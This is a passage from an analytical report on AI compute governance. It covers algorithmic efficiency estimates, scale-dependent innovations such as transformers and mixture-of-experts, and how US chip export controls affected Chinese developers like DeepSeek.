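An AI developer with less compute gets a less capable model. Under the corrected formula, a developer with a hundredth of a rival's compute and the same methods ends up with about 2.3 times the reducible loss. By contrast, a country with a hundredth of a rival's computing power might still build the same bomb. The difference is smaller when a user needs a model for only one skill. Once the model is good enough at that skill, extra training compute matters little for that use, much as extra precision in a simulation matters little once a bomb designer knows the design will work.

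### What simulation and training have in common

Better algorithms have sped up simulation as much as faster machines have. Keyes (2012) uses the example of the Poisson equation, a standard problem that describes gravity and electric fields, among other things. Over 36 years, transistor density doubled 24 times, a factor of roughly 16 million, and improved algorithms made the calculation faster by about the same factor. The number of operations grew as the seventh power of the number of cells along each side of the grid with the early method, and as the third power with the later one. The later method therefore reduces the number of operations by a factor of 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, on a grid with 64 cells a side, but by only about 65,000 on a grid with 16.

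The new algorithm therefore most benefited people who had enough computing power to solve large problems. Something similar may be true of AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the most important algorithmic improvements were scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage over older methods grows with the compute used.

Simulation and training both need real-world data. A simulation starts from known laws, and physicists use measurements to supply missing values and check the result, while a language model learns nearly everything from its data. In either case, extra computing can't fully make up for missing data. According to the corrected formula, even with unlimited compute, Chinchilla's developers could have removed only about half of the remaining reducible loss by using a larger model without more text. Similarly,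 the Energy Department found in 1998 that countries with good test data gained more from faster computers.

Learned models have also begun to replace parts of simulations. A researcher runs a computationally intensive simulation many times, then trains a neural network, called a surrogate, on the inputs and results to predict further results. The National Academies report that surrogates can be several orders of magnitude faster than the original programs, which makes it possible to screen large numbers of candidate materials or structures. As with other trained models, the researcher does most of the computing once, and can then share the surrogate with people who could not have run the original simulations.

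In 2023 the National Academies saw serious limits to surrogates for nuclear weapons. Data are sparse, failures are rare, and a network may give bad answers without warning outside the range of its training examples. The Academies also reported an estimate that training a surrogate for the full three-dimensional behaviour of an engineered system would take hundreds of exaflop-years. One exaflop-year is a billion billion operations a second for a year, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even a hundred would be about 90 times the example training run. The committee expected AI to complement traditional simulation rather than replace it, but it was considering programmes that need great confidence in their results. A designer who only wants to discard bad ideas quickly can accept a less reliable surrogate.

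### Which lessons from weapons history apply

In AI, as in the weapons programmes, a shortage of computers is not always the bottleneck, and better methods can replace some of the hardware. The speed limits for exported computers were raised repeatedly, and a fixed limit on training compute could also become outdated, because better algorithms will let developers do more below it.

Scarce computing power can also lead people to wrong conclusions, as it did at the 1946 conference on the Super. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published an influential study of language models, based mostly on small training runs. They advised developers with ten times as much compute to make their models 5.5 times as large but to use only 1.8 times as much text. Many of the large models that followed were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the advice after they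 tried larger models and adjusted the training schedule to the amount of data. The small scale of the earlier experiments was only one cause of the error, but a developer with few chips has to rely on small experiments more often and has fewer chances to discover that they are misleading.

Other lessons from weapons development do not apply to training. China's theorists worked with modest computing equipment, but they were using it to find a design, which industry then built. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of how much compute an advanced AI model needs. The history of weapons development probably understates how much a shortage of compute would delay the first developer to train a dangerous model.

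The history of nuclear weapons would lead us to overestimate how hard it is for later users to acquire a dangerous AI capability. China and France each had to run a full programme and make their own materials, even after others had shown that a hydrogen bomb was possible. But a group that obtains a model's weights can skip the training run, so restrictions on training chips would not delay it. It would need only enough computing power to run the model.

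## Experiments on whether better algorithms depend on compute

A tenfold cut in compute delays a developer by about 2.1 years if methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year. If the cut also slows the yearly gain to about 1.7 times, half the old pace on a logarithmic scale, recovery takes 4.2 years. If the improvements work only in large training runs, the developer may never recover.

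Researchers may need compute to discover better methods, or they may need little compute to discover the methods but more to benefit from them. A limit on experiments slows progress only if discovery takes a lot of compute, but a limit on the size of training runs could slow it even if discovery takes almost none.

### What the yearly estimates measure

The range of 3 to 60 times a year that Barnett cites in *The Closing Window* covers estimates of different things. The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated how much less compute developers needed each year to reach the same performance in pre-training, the initial training on text. They took the formula Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted for loss and replaced the numbers of parameters and tokens with "effective"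 numbers that grow exponentially with the calendar year. A model from 2020 therefore counts as having more parameters and more text than a model from 2015 with the same actual amounts of both. The growth rates that best fit the historical losses imply that the compute needed fell threefold each year.

This method assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, and that small training runs gained as much as large ones. In an overview for Epoch AI, one of the paper's authors calls the assumption of equal methods "clearly false". If developers with more compute also had better methods, some of the apparent progress over time comes from using more compute. According to the overview, Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

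*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many different tests on a single scale and estimates a gain of about six times a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models. It includes some of the work that developers do after pre-training. Its model is a straight line:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

In the main estimate, better methods raise only b, so a developer gains the same amount at any level of compute. If they raised the slope k instead, the gain would grow with compute. The paper mentions this possibility but leaves it for future work.

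The highest figures come from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. Scher grouped models by their score on an index of ten tests, found the ones that had reached each score with the least training compute so far, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median rate was 16 times a year and a weighted average was 57. Estimates for individual score levels ranged from 2 to almost 30,000 times a year, and some rest on only two or three models. Overall, Scher expected a rate of 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2 and 200.

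Scher measured how fast followers catch up, and followers can use distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Such figures leave out the teacher's compute. If only the followers are short of chips, they can still distil the leader's models. If everyone is short, there may be no stronger model to learn from, and a rate of 16 or 60 times a year would greatly overstate how fast better methods make up for the shortage. Recent models also tend to use more inference compute, and developers have tuned them more closely to the tests, so the comparison makes them look better than they are.

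*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three well-known estimates all put efficiency gains at three- or fourfold a year. Some of these estimates concern the cost of training models and others the cost of running them, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI's overview gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. All these numbers come from historical records in which methods and compute improved together, so they can't show how fast efficiency would have risen if compute had stayed the same.

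### Comparing old and new designs at several scales

OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, even though the two models have fairly similar designs. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find out where such large gains could have come from.

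They began with ablations, in which a researcher replaces one modern component with an older one and measures how much extra compute the model needs to reach the same loss. They tested changes such as how a small model records word order and how training adjusts its weights. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains, including the one from switching to the modern type of network, multiplied to 21.7 times, but the changes together gave only 7.9 times. Even after they added generous allowances from other studies for better data and untested improvements, the total stayed below 100 times. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a gain of 22,000 times over the same period.

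Gundlach and colleagues then looked for improvements whose benefits grow with scale. They compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. As training compute C grew, the reducible loss fell in proportion to C⁻⁰·⁰⁹³ for transformers and C⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷ for LSTMs.

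Because of this small difference, matching a transformer trained with compute C takes an LSTM compute proportional to C raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's advantage grows as C⁰·³⁹, so ten times the compute multiplies it by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 times at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower one. A transformer with 2017 components improved with scale almost exactly as fast as a modern one, so the smaller changes since then seem to help about equally at every scale.

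Gundlach and colleagues identified a second scale-dependent improvement by calculation, Hoffmann and colleagues' correction of the 2020 advice on dividing compute between model size and training text. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by almost nothing at 10²⁰ FLOP, about sevenfold at 10²³ and more than fortyfold at 10²⁵. These figures are rough because the formula uses constants from 2022 that Besiroglu and colleagues later revised, and because nobody knows how many developers had followed the original advice.

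In the latest version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023, and estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the corrected advice for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. The first two improvements depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Other writers often quote a gain of more than 20,000 times, which comes from an earlier version of the paper and a larger compute budget. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20 times, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over a decade.

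The total is very uncertain because it depends on extending a trend across about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls "heroically extrapolating". If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The finding that scale matters is more certain than the total, because the two scale-dependent improvements account for most of the gain throughout that range of totals.

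If the finding is right, researchers can measure rapid algorithmic progress even when no one discovers a better algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which divide a network into parts and use only a few of them for each token. They assume that this design always makes a transformer twice as efficient. As developers train such models with more compute, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but it remains twice that of an ordinary transformer. If compute stopped growing, the apparent progress relative to LSTMs would stop too.

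The fixed factor of two may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute and reaches 7 to 20 times. If so, past progress depended even more on scale.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in data, which may have been very important. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better training data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining published model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and training them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They judged the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together,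 they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period.

This is much slower than three times a year, as one would expect if many gains appear only at larger scales. Patel and Han give that as one explanation, but they also left out some improvements, including synthetic data and better ways of running models.

Improvements in training data may help developers with little compute the most. A small model can absorb only a limited amount, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large model needs so much text that strict filtering may leave too little. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If so, a developer short of chips could partly make up for the shortage by choosing data well, and would learn how from small experiments.

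### Sorting innovations by scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided seven well-known innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scales. They classed transformers and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent. From published results, they estimated that transformers were 20 to 50 times as efficient as earlier designs and that mixture-of-experts models were 7 to 11 times as efficient as ordinary transformers. None of the compute-independent innovations reduced the number of operations by as much as half.

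They then trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, with and without some of these innovations. The table gives the gain in training efficiency, and a number below one means the change made training less efficient. Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to others in the text.

| Change | What it does | Their class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
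|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Relates each token to only some earlier ones | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Rearranges the attention calculation to suit the chip | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
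| Rotary embeddings | Record word order | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The three independent changes together | | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it, since the compute-independent changes work even in tiny models. This conclusion is reasonable, but the experiments only weakly support classifying changes as compute-independent or compute-dependent. The combined gain from the independent changes almost halved when the model roughly doubled in size. The dependent changes went from harmful to nearly harmless, which doesn't show that they help at scale. The published losses also don't fit these figures. In the larger model, both dependent changes reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's own definition should give a gain of at least one.

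The tests were also small and incomplete. The larger model had less than a tenth of the parameters of the full GPT-2, and the researchers stopped after 50,000 training steps, while full training takes about 600,000. They lacked the resources to test mixture-of-experts models and did not compare transformers with older designs, although mixture-of-experts and the transformer account for most of the gain they attribute to scale. Multi-query attention is mainly a way to run models faster, so its effect on training is a poor measure of its value. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers and LSTMs is better evidence, even though it used even smaller models.

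### What innovations cost to discover

Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, went further in an article about it, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, and wrote that researchers had needed a lot of compute to develop the largest advances, not just to benefit from them. The history of the transformer contradicts this. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), all the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs. A single chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could repeat them in about 28 hours. In the revised version of their paper, Sanderson and colleagues accept that researchers often find compute-dependent innovations in small experiments.

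Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models: Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, whose developer was short of advanced chips. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the original paper's reported experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Several of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could know the answer would be the same without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware, such as ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, which took hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023.

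Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. A cap on total operations at the number used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half, and so would a cap of eight H100s per developer. He concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably don't slow it much in rival countries.

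Losing half of the innovations could matter more than this suggests. If the lost half had contributed half of the progress on a logarithmic scale, a threefold yearly gain would fall to 1.7-fold, which would double the delay from any cut in compute. The effect could be larger or smaller, because a minor adjustment counts as much as the transformer in the catalogue.

The catalogue also leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that companies keep secret, so finding these innovations took more compute than Barnett's figures indicate. But researchers who had plenty of compute had little reason to save it. Under a cap, they could have stopped unpromising runs early, used smaller models or run their hardware for longer.

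Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If this continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level, well below what developers used for frontier training in 2025, might then slow discovery. But researchers may be running larger experiments because they have more chips, rather than because good ideas have become harder to test.

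### Cheap to find, valuable only at scale

Barnett's catalogue and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Researchers found the transformer with a tiny amount of compute, so a strict cap on experiments would not have prevented its discovery. But its advantage over an LSTM was modest in small training runs and reached several hundredfold only in large ones, so a developer limited to small runs could have known all about the transformer and gained little from it.

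Limits on training runs may therefore stay effective for longer than the usual estimates imply. Using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose compute kept growing. For a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the one-time switch to transformers. Forethought concludes that governments that cap the largest training runs have less need to restrict research as well. By the same reasoning, it would be hard to hold back algorithms while letting compute grow, because with enough compute even a badly built transformer beats an LSTM so clearly that someone would be bound to notice.

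However, past progress may be a poor guide to what would happen in a long compute shortage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Experiments on existing methods can't rule this out, because researchers have so far had little reason to look for the alternatives.

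### What small experiments cannot show

Developers already rely on small experiments to choose their methods. Sanderson and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who describes researchers trying many ideas at small scale, testing the promising ones at medium scale and using those that still work in larger runs. Small runs can help predict the results of larger ones. OpenAI reported that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. If an improvement grows steadily with scale, researchers may be able to detect the trend in small runs, even when the gain at that scale is slight.

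Researchers can't be sure that the trend will continue at larger scale. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. Some problems also arise only in large runs. Patel and Han point out that long training on many chips can become unstable or run out of memory, and that much research on model design has aimed to prevent this. An innovation that makes a huge run possible may bring no gain in a small one.

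Small models are an especially poor guide to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces its successes. A model too weak to solve any of the problems has no successes to reinforce. Forethought therefore thinks this kind of training probably depends strongly on scale, but knows of no conclusive evidence. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress in AI, but neither Gundlach and colleagues' experiments nor Barnett's catalogue covers it.

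The amount of compute used in a "small" experiment has also grown. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI could advance, argued that researchers can extrapolate from modest experiments and don't need many runs at the frontier. Josephson replied that a small experiment at a leading company now takes dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can use. Even in a shortage, a company with a few thousand chips could run many experiments of that size, but a cap of eight H100s would make them impractical.

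## What happened to AI developers short of chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, while American developers have been able to buy as many as they could afford. Developers in both countries can read the same published research, so comparing them is close to a natural experiment on a chip shortage. The comparison is imperfect because some restricted chips still reached China, officials repeatedly changed the restrictions, and Chinese developers might have trailed American ones anyway.

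### The controls and the chips that got through

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the first rules directly targeted the computing infrastructure behind frontier AI. Like the supercomputer limits of the 1990s, they allowed products just below the threshold. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed a version of its H100 for Chinese buyers, the H800, with slower connections between chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that officials closed loopholes and tightened the limits on chipmaking tools in October 2023 and December 2024.

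In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip now two generations behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the rule that followed in January 2026 required officials to judge each application separately and let exporters send China at most half as many chips as they shipped to American customers. It also required the chips to pass independent tests in the United States, where they faced a 25% tariff.

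Chinese firms received few of the chips that US officials approved for them. By May 2026 officials had approved about 880,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*. Tencent alone had permission to buy 150,000, Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. But the official records mark these chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, Li still described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

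Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Beijing restricts these imports because it wants companies to use Chinese chips, so by the end of 2026 it was causing part of the shortage.

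Several large Chinese internet companies had nevertheless obtained about 10,000 H200s each. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H200s could complete the example training run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That run would use about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, used to train V3, released in December 2024.

### DeepSeek from V3 to V4

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming six operations per active parameter per token.

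DeepSeek's initial training lasted less than two months, and the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek had divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, using about a tenth for final training runs, the total would have been closer to $56 million.

Sanderson and colleagues compare V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse but took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as the 37 billion V3 uses. Meta trained Llama on a similar amount of text, so nearly all of the saving in chip-hours came from the mixture-of-experts design, which researchers had published years before the controls.

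DeepSeek seems to have made up for its weaker chips with more specialised engineering. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory than the usual 16-bit ones, and let the chips calculate while data travelled between them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes such techniques as counterbalancing the H800's limited bandwidth. As a result, DeepSeek got about as much work from an hour on an H800 as Meta got from an hour on an H100.

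DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A year after V3, the company's report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributed the successor model's narrower knowledge of the world, compared with leading closed models, to "fewer total training FLOPs". DeepSeek planned to use more compute for initial training. V3.2 also typically needed longer outputs to match the quality of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so users needed more inference compute.

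In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, used about a quarter as much compute. V4-Pro's initial training used three times as much compute as V3's had 16 months earlier. If DeepSeek's training compute had grown at the recent frontier rate of around 4.5 times a year, V4-Pro would have used more than seven times as much as V3.

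V4-Pro's final run was still small compared with the computing power of the chips in China. At the same speed per chip, V3's cluster could have finished the initial training in about 160 days, and 10,000 H200s could do it in about a month. If DeepSeek was short of compute, the shortage probably hurt the experiments before the run, the reinforcement learning after it and the service to users more than the run itself.

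Many of V4's new methods save inference compute. When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 needed, and a tenth of the memory for earlier text. Other methods make training more efficient. DeepSeek adopted Muon, a newer rule for adjusting a model's weights that converges faster, and ran more of the calculation and communication at the same time. Before further training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most tests with about 40% less compute, although better data also contributed.

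Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Tom's Hardware reports that it used Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Daily Sabah's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI*, published before the release, mentions allegations that DeepSeek used thousands of Nvidia's far better Blackwell chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling "far-fetched".

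Huawei's chips probably did not do all of the training for DeepSeek's V4. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training. That article and *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) both describe a claim by the Shenzhen government that 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips had handled the later stages of training for a DeepSeek model. The claim would hardly have been news if Ascend chips had already trained the whole of V4. DeepSeek plans to use them as the main training hardware for V5 in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026).

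Moving to Huawei chips probably delayed DeepSeek's V4. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software for Huawei's Ascend chips. But V4's training had also been unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss, and DeepSeek says nobody fully understands the two remedies it found. A company with plenty of Nvidia chips could have had the same trouble, so it is hard to know how much of the 16-month gap between V3 and V4 was due to chips.

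The shortage continued after the release. In October 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) said that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and was giving Huawei engineering help and difficult workloads in return for hardware. Other Chinese companies were turning to domestic chips. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei chips, and Alibaba announced a data centre with 10,000 chips of its own design.

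### How far Chinese and open models trail

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The estimate uses an index that combines the results of many tests, and Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag is also a rough guide to how far Chinese models trail. DeepSeek judged that its V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning tests.

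The lag looks longer on some specialised tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, but warned against generalising from this figure. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months on cyber tasks and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

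These estimates measure how long ago a closed model first matched today's best open one, which can make the distance to the current frontier look small. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model had reached 60. Epoch AI equates its four-month lag with a gap of 8 points. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other.

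### Lost months or induced efficiency

The measured lag is a rough upper limit on how long the chip shortage has delayed Chinese developers. If they would have kept level with American developers given enough chips, the shortage delayed them by the whole lag, which is four to seven months on most of these measures. If they would have trailed anyway for other reasons, the delay was shorter. It could be longer than the lag only if they would otherwise have taken the lead.

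Even the upper limit is short given the difference in compute. The table gives Epoch AI's training compute estimates and index scores. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are labeled speculative.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
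| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

The Chinese models in the table used less than a tenth of GPT-5's compute. Having a tenth of the compute should delay a developer by 2.1 years at the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, and by a little under seven months at the highest. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 equalled GPT-5's score in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out. If GLM-5.1's developer was similarly short of compute, it caught up almost as fast as the highest estimate implies.

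That estimate is of how quickly followers catch up. Chinese developers were following companies that had plenty of chips, so their record is weak evidence of what would happen if every developer were short of them.

Some commentators think the export controls helped China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that they "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers had to learn to use limited compute more efficiently. DeepSeek's record supports only part of this. The H800's slow connections gave DeepSeek's engineers a strong reason to improve communication between chips, but the company's largest saving came from a design that was already public. A developer with more chips can use the same methods in larger training runs. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so American companies can adopt them without going through a shortage.

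Adapting to the shortage also took time. Engineers spent months fitting software to Huawei's chips when they could have been building better models. Chinese companies evidently did not see scarcity as an advantage, since HeadTopics reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for more than 1.1 million American chips for data centres in South-East Asia. The shortage may still help China's chip industry in the long run. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028, which would reduce the effect of later American controls on the company.

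The two V4 models offer a cleaner test of what less compute costs, because one company trained both with similar data and methods. V4-Pro took about four times as much training compute as V4-Flash. With both models reasoning at maximum length, DeepSeek measured these scores:

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Longer tasks at a computer terminal | 56.9 | 67.9 |
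| Factual questions | 34.1 | 57.9 |

Long reasoning helped V4-Flash far more with programming than with facts. Without it, the model scored 55.2 on programming and 23.1 on factual questions. A developer short of training compute can therefore use inference compute to make up much of the loss on some tasks, but much less of it on tasks that depend on broad knowledge. This fits DeepSeek's explanation of V3.2's weakness. But other factors matter too, because V4-Pro scored higher on the factual questions than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which got 45.3 and probably took more compute to train.

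### Stockpiles, rented chips and borrowed knowledge

DeepSeek was less short of chips than the official restrictions suggest. It began as a side project of a hedge fund that had a stock of powerful Nvidia processors, according to Daily Sabah. Nvidia had also designed the H800s in V3's cluster to comply with the rules. V3 therefore provides evidence about the loose early controls but little about the stricter ones that followed.

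Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* points out that the controls did not stop most users in China from using data centres in other countries. American officials refused ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications for chips in South-East Asia. But according to HeadTopics, data centres worldwide did not need a licence to rent large amounts of computing on American chips to companies based in China until 19 November 2026.

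Smuggling makes the size of the shortage even less certain. Tom's Hardware reports several investigations into whether DeepSeek acquired restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Owners of smuggled chips have reason to hide them, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses a database that covers only 10 to 20% of China's estimated computing performance. If Chinese developers had much more compute than outsiders think, their short lag is weaker evidence that compute can be replaced.

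Chinese developers may also have benefited from American chips indirectly, by distilling American models. DeepSeek openly distils its own models, and has transferred some of R1's reasoning to V3 and the skills of several specialised models to V4. Tom's Hardware reported that the United States was escalating accusations of AI theft when V4 came out. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, restricting their access to the leading models might hold them back more than denying them a few thousand chips.

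DeepSeek benefited from published research, which it could use without copying anyone's model. *DeepSeek-V4* credits other researchers with the Muon optimizer, and one of its two remedies for unstable training came from an OpenAI publication. Others had already used the compute needed to develop these methods, so DeepSeek only had to adapt them.

Differences in talent and money could bias the comparison in either direction, because an unusually able team can hide the effect of a shortage and a poorly funded or inexperienced one can make it look worse. In the table, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 5 points higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came out within two weeks of it and used almost the same compute. The two companies may have had different goals for these models, but the result doesn't suggest that the Chinese team was less skilled. DeepSeek's chief executive may have been right that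 his company had enough money, but it was backed by a hedge fund, and other Chinese developers may not have had enough.

### Delays at companies with plenty of chips

American companies with plenty of chips have also fallen behind. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, xAI used more than seven times as much training compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5 a month later, but Grok 4 scored lower. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although it had enough chips for a larger run.

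OpenAI might still have done worse with DeepSeek's chips. It could use the compute it saved on GPT-5 for experiments and serving users, whereas a developer short of chips can do more training, run more experiments or serve more users only by cutting back on the others. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

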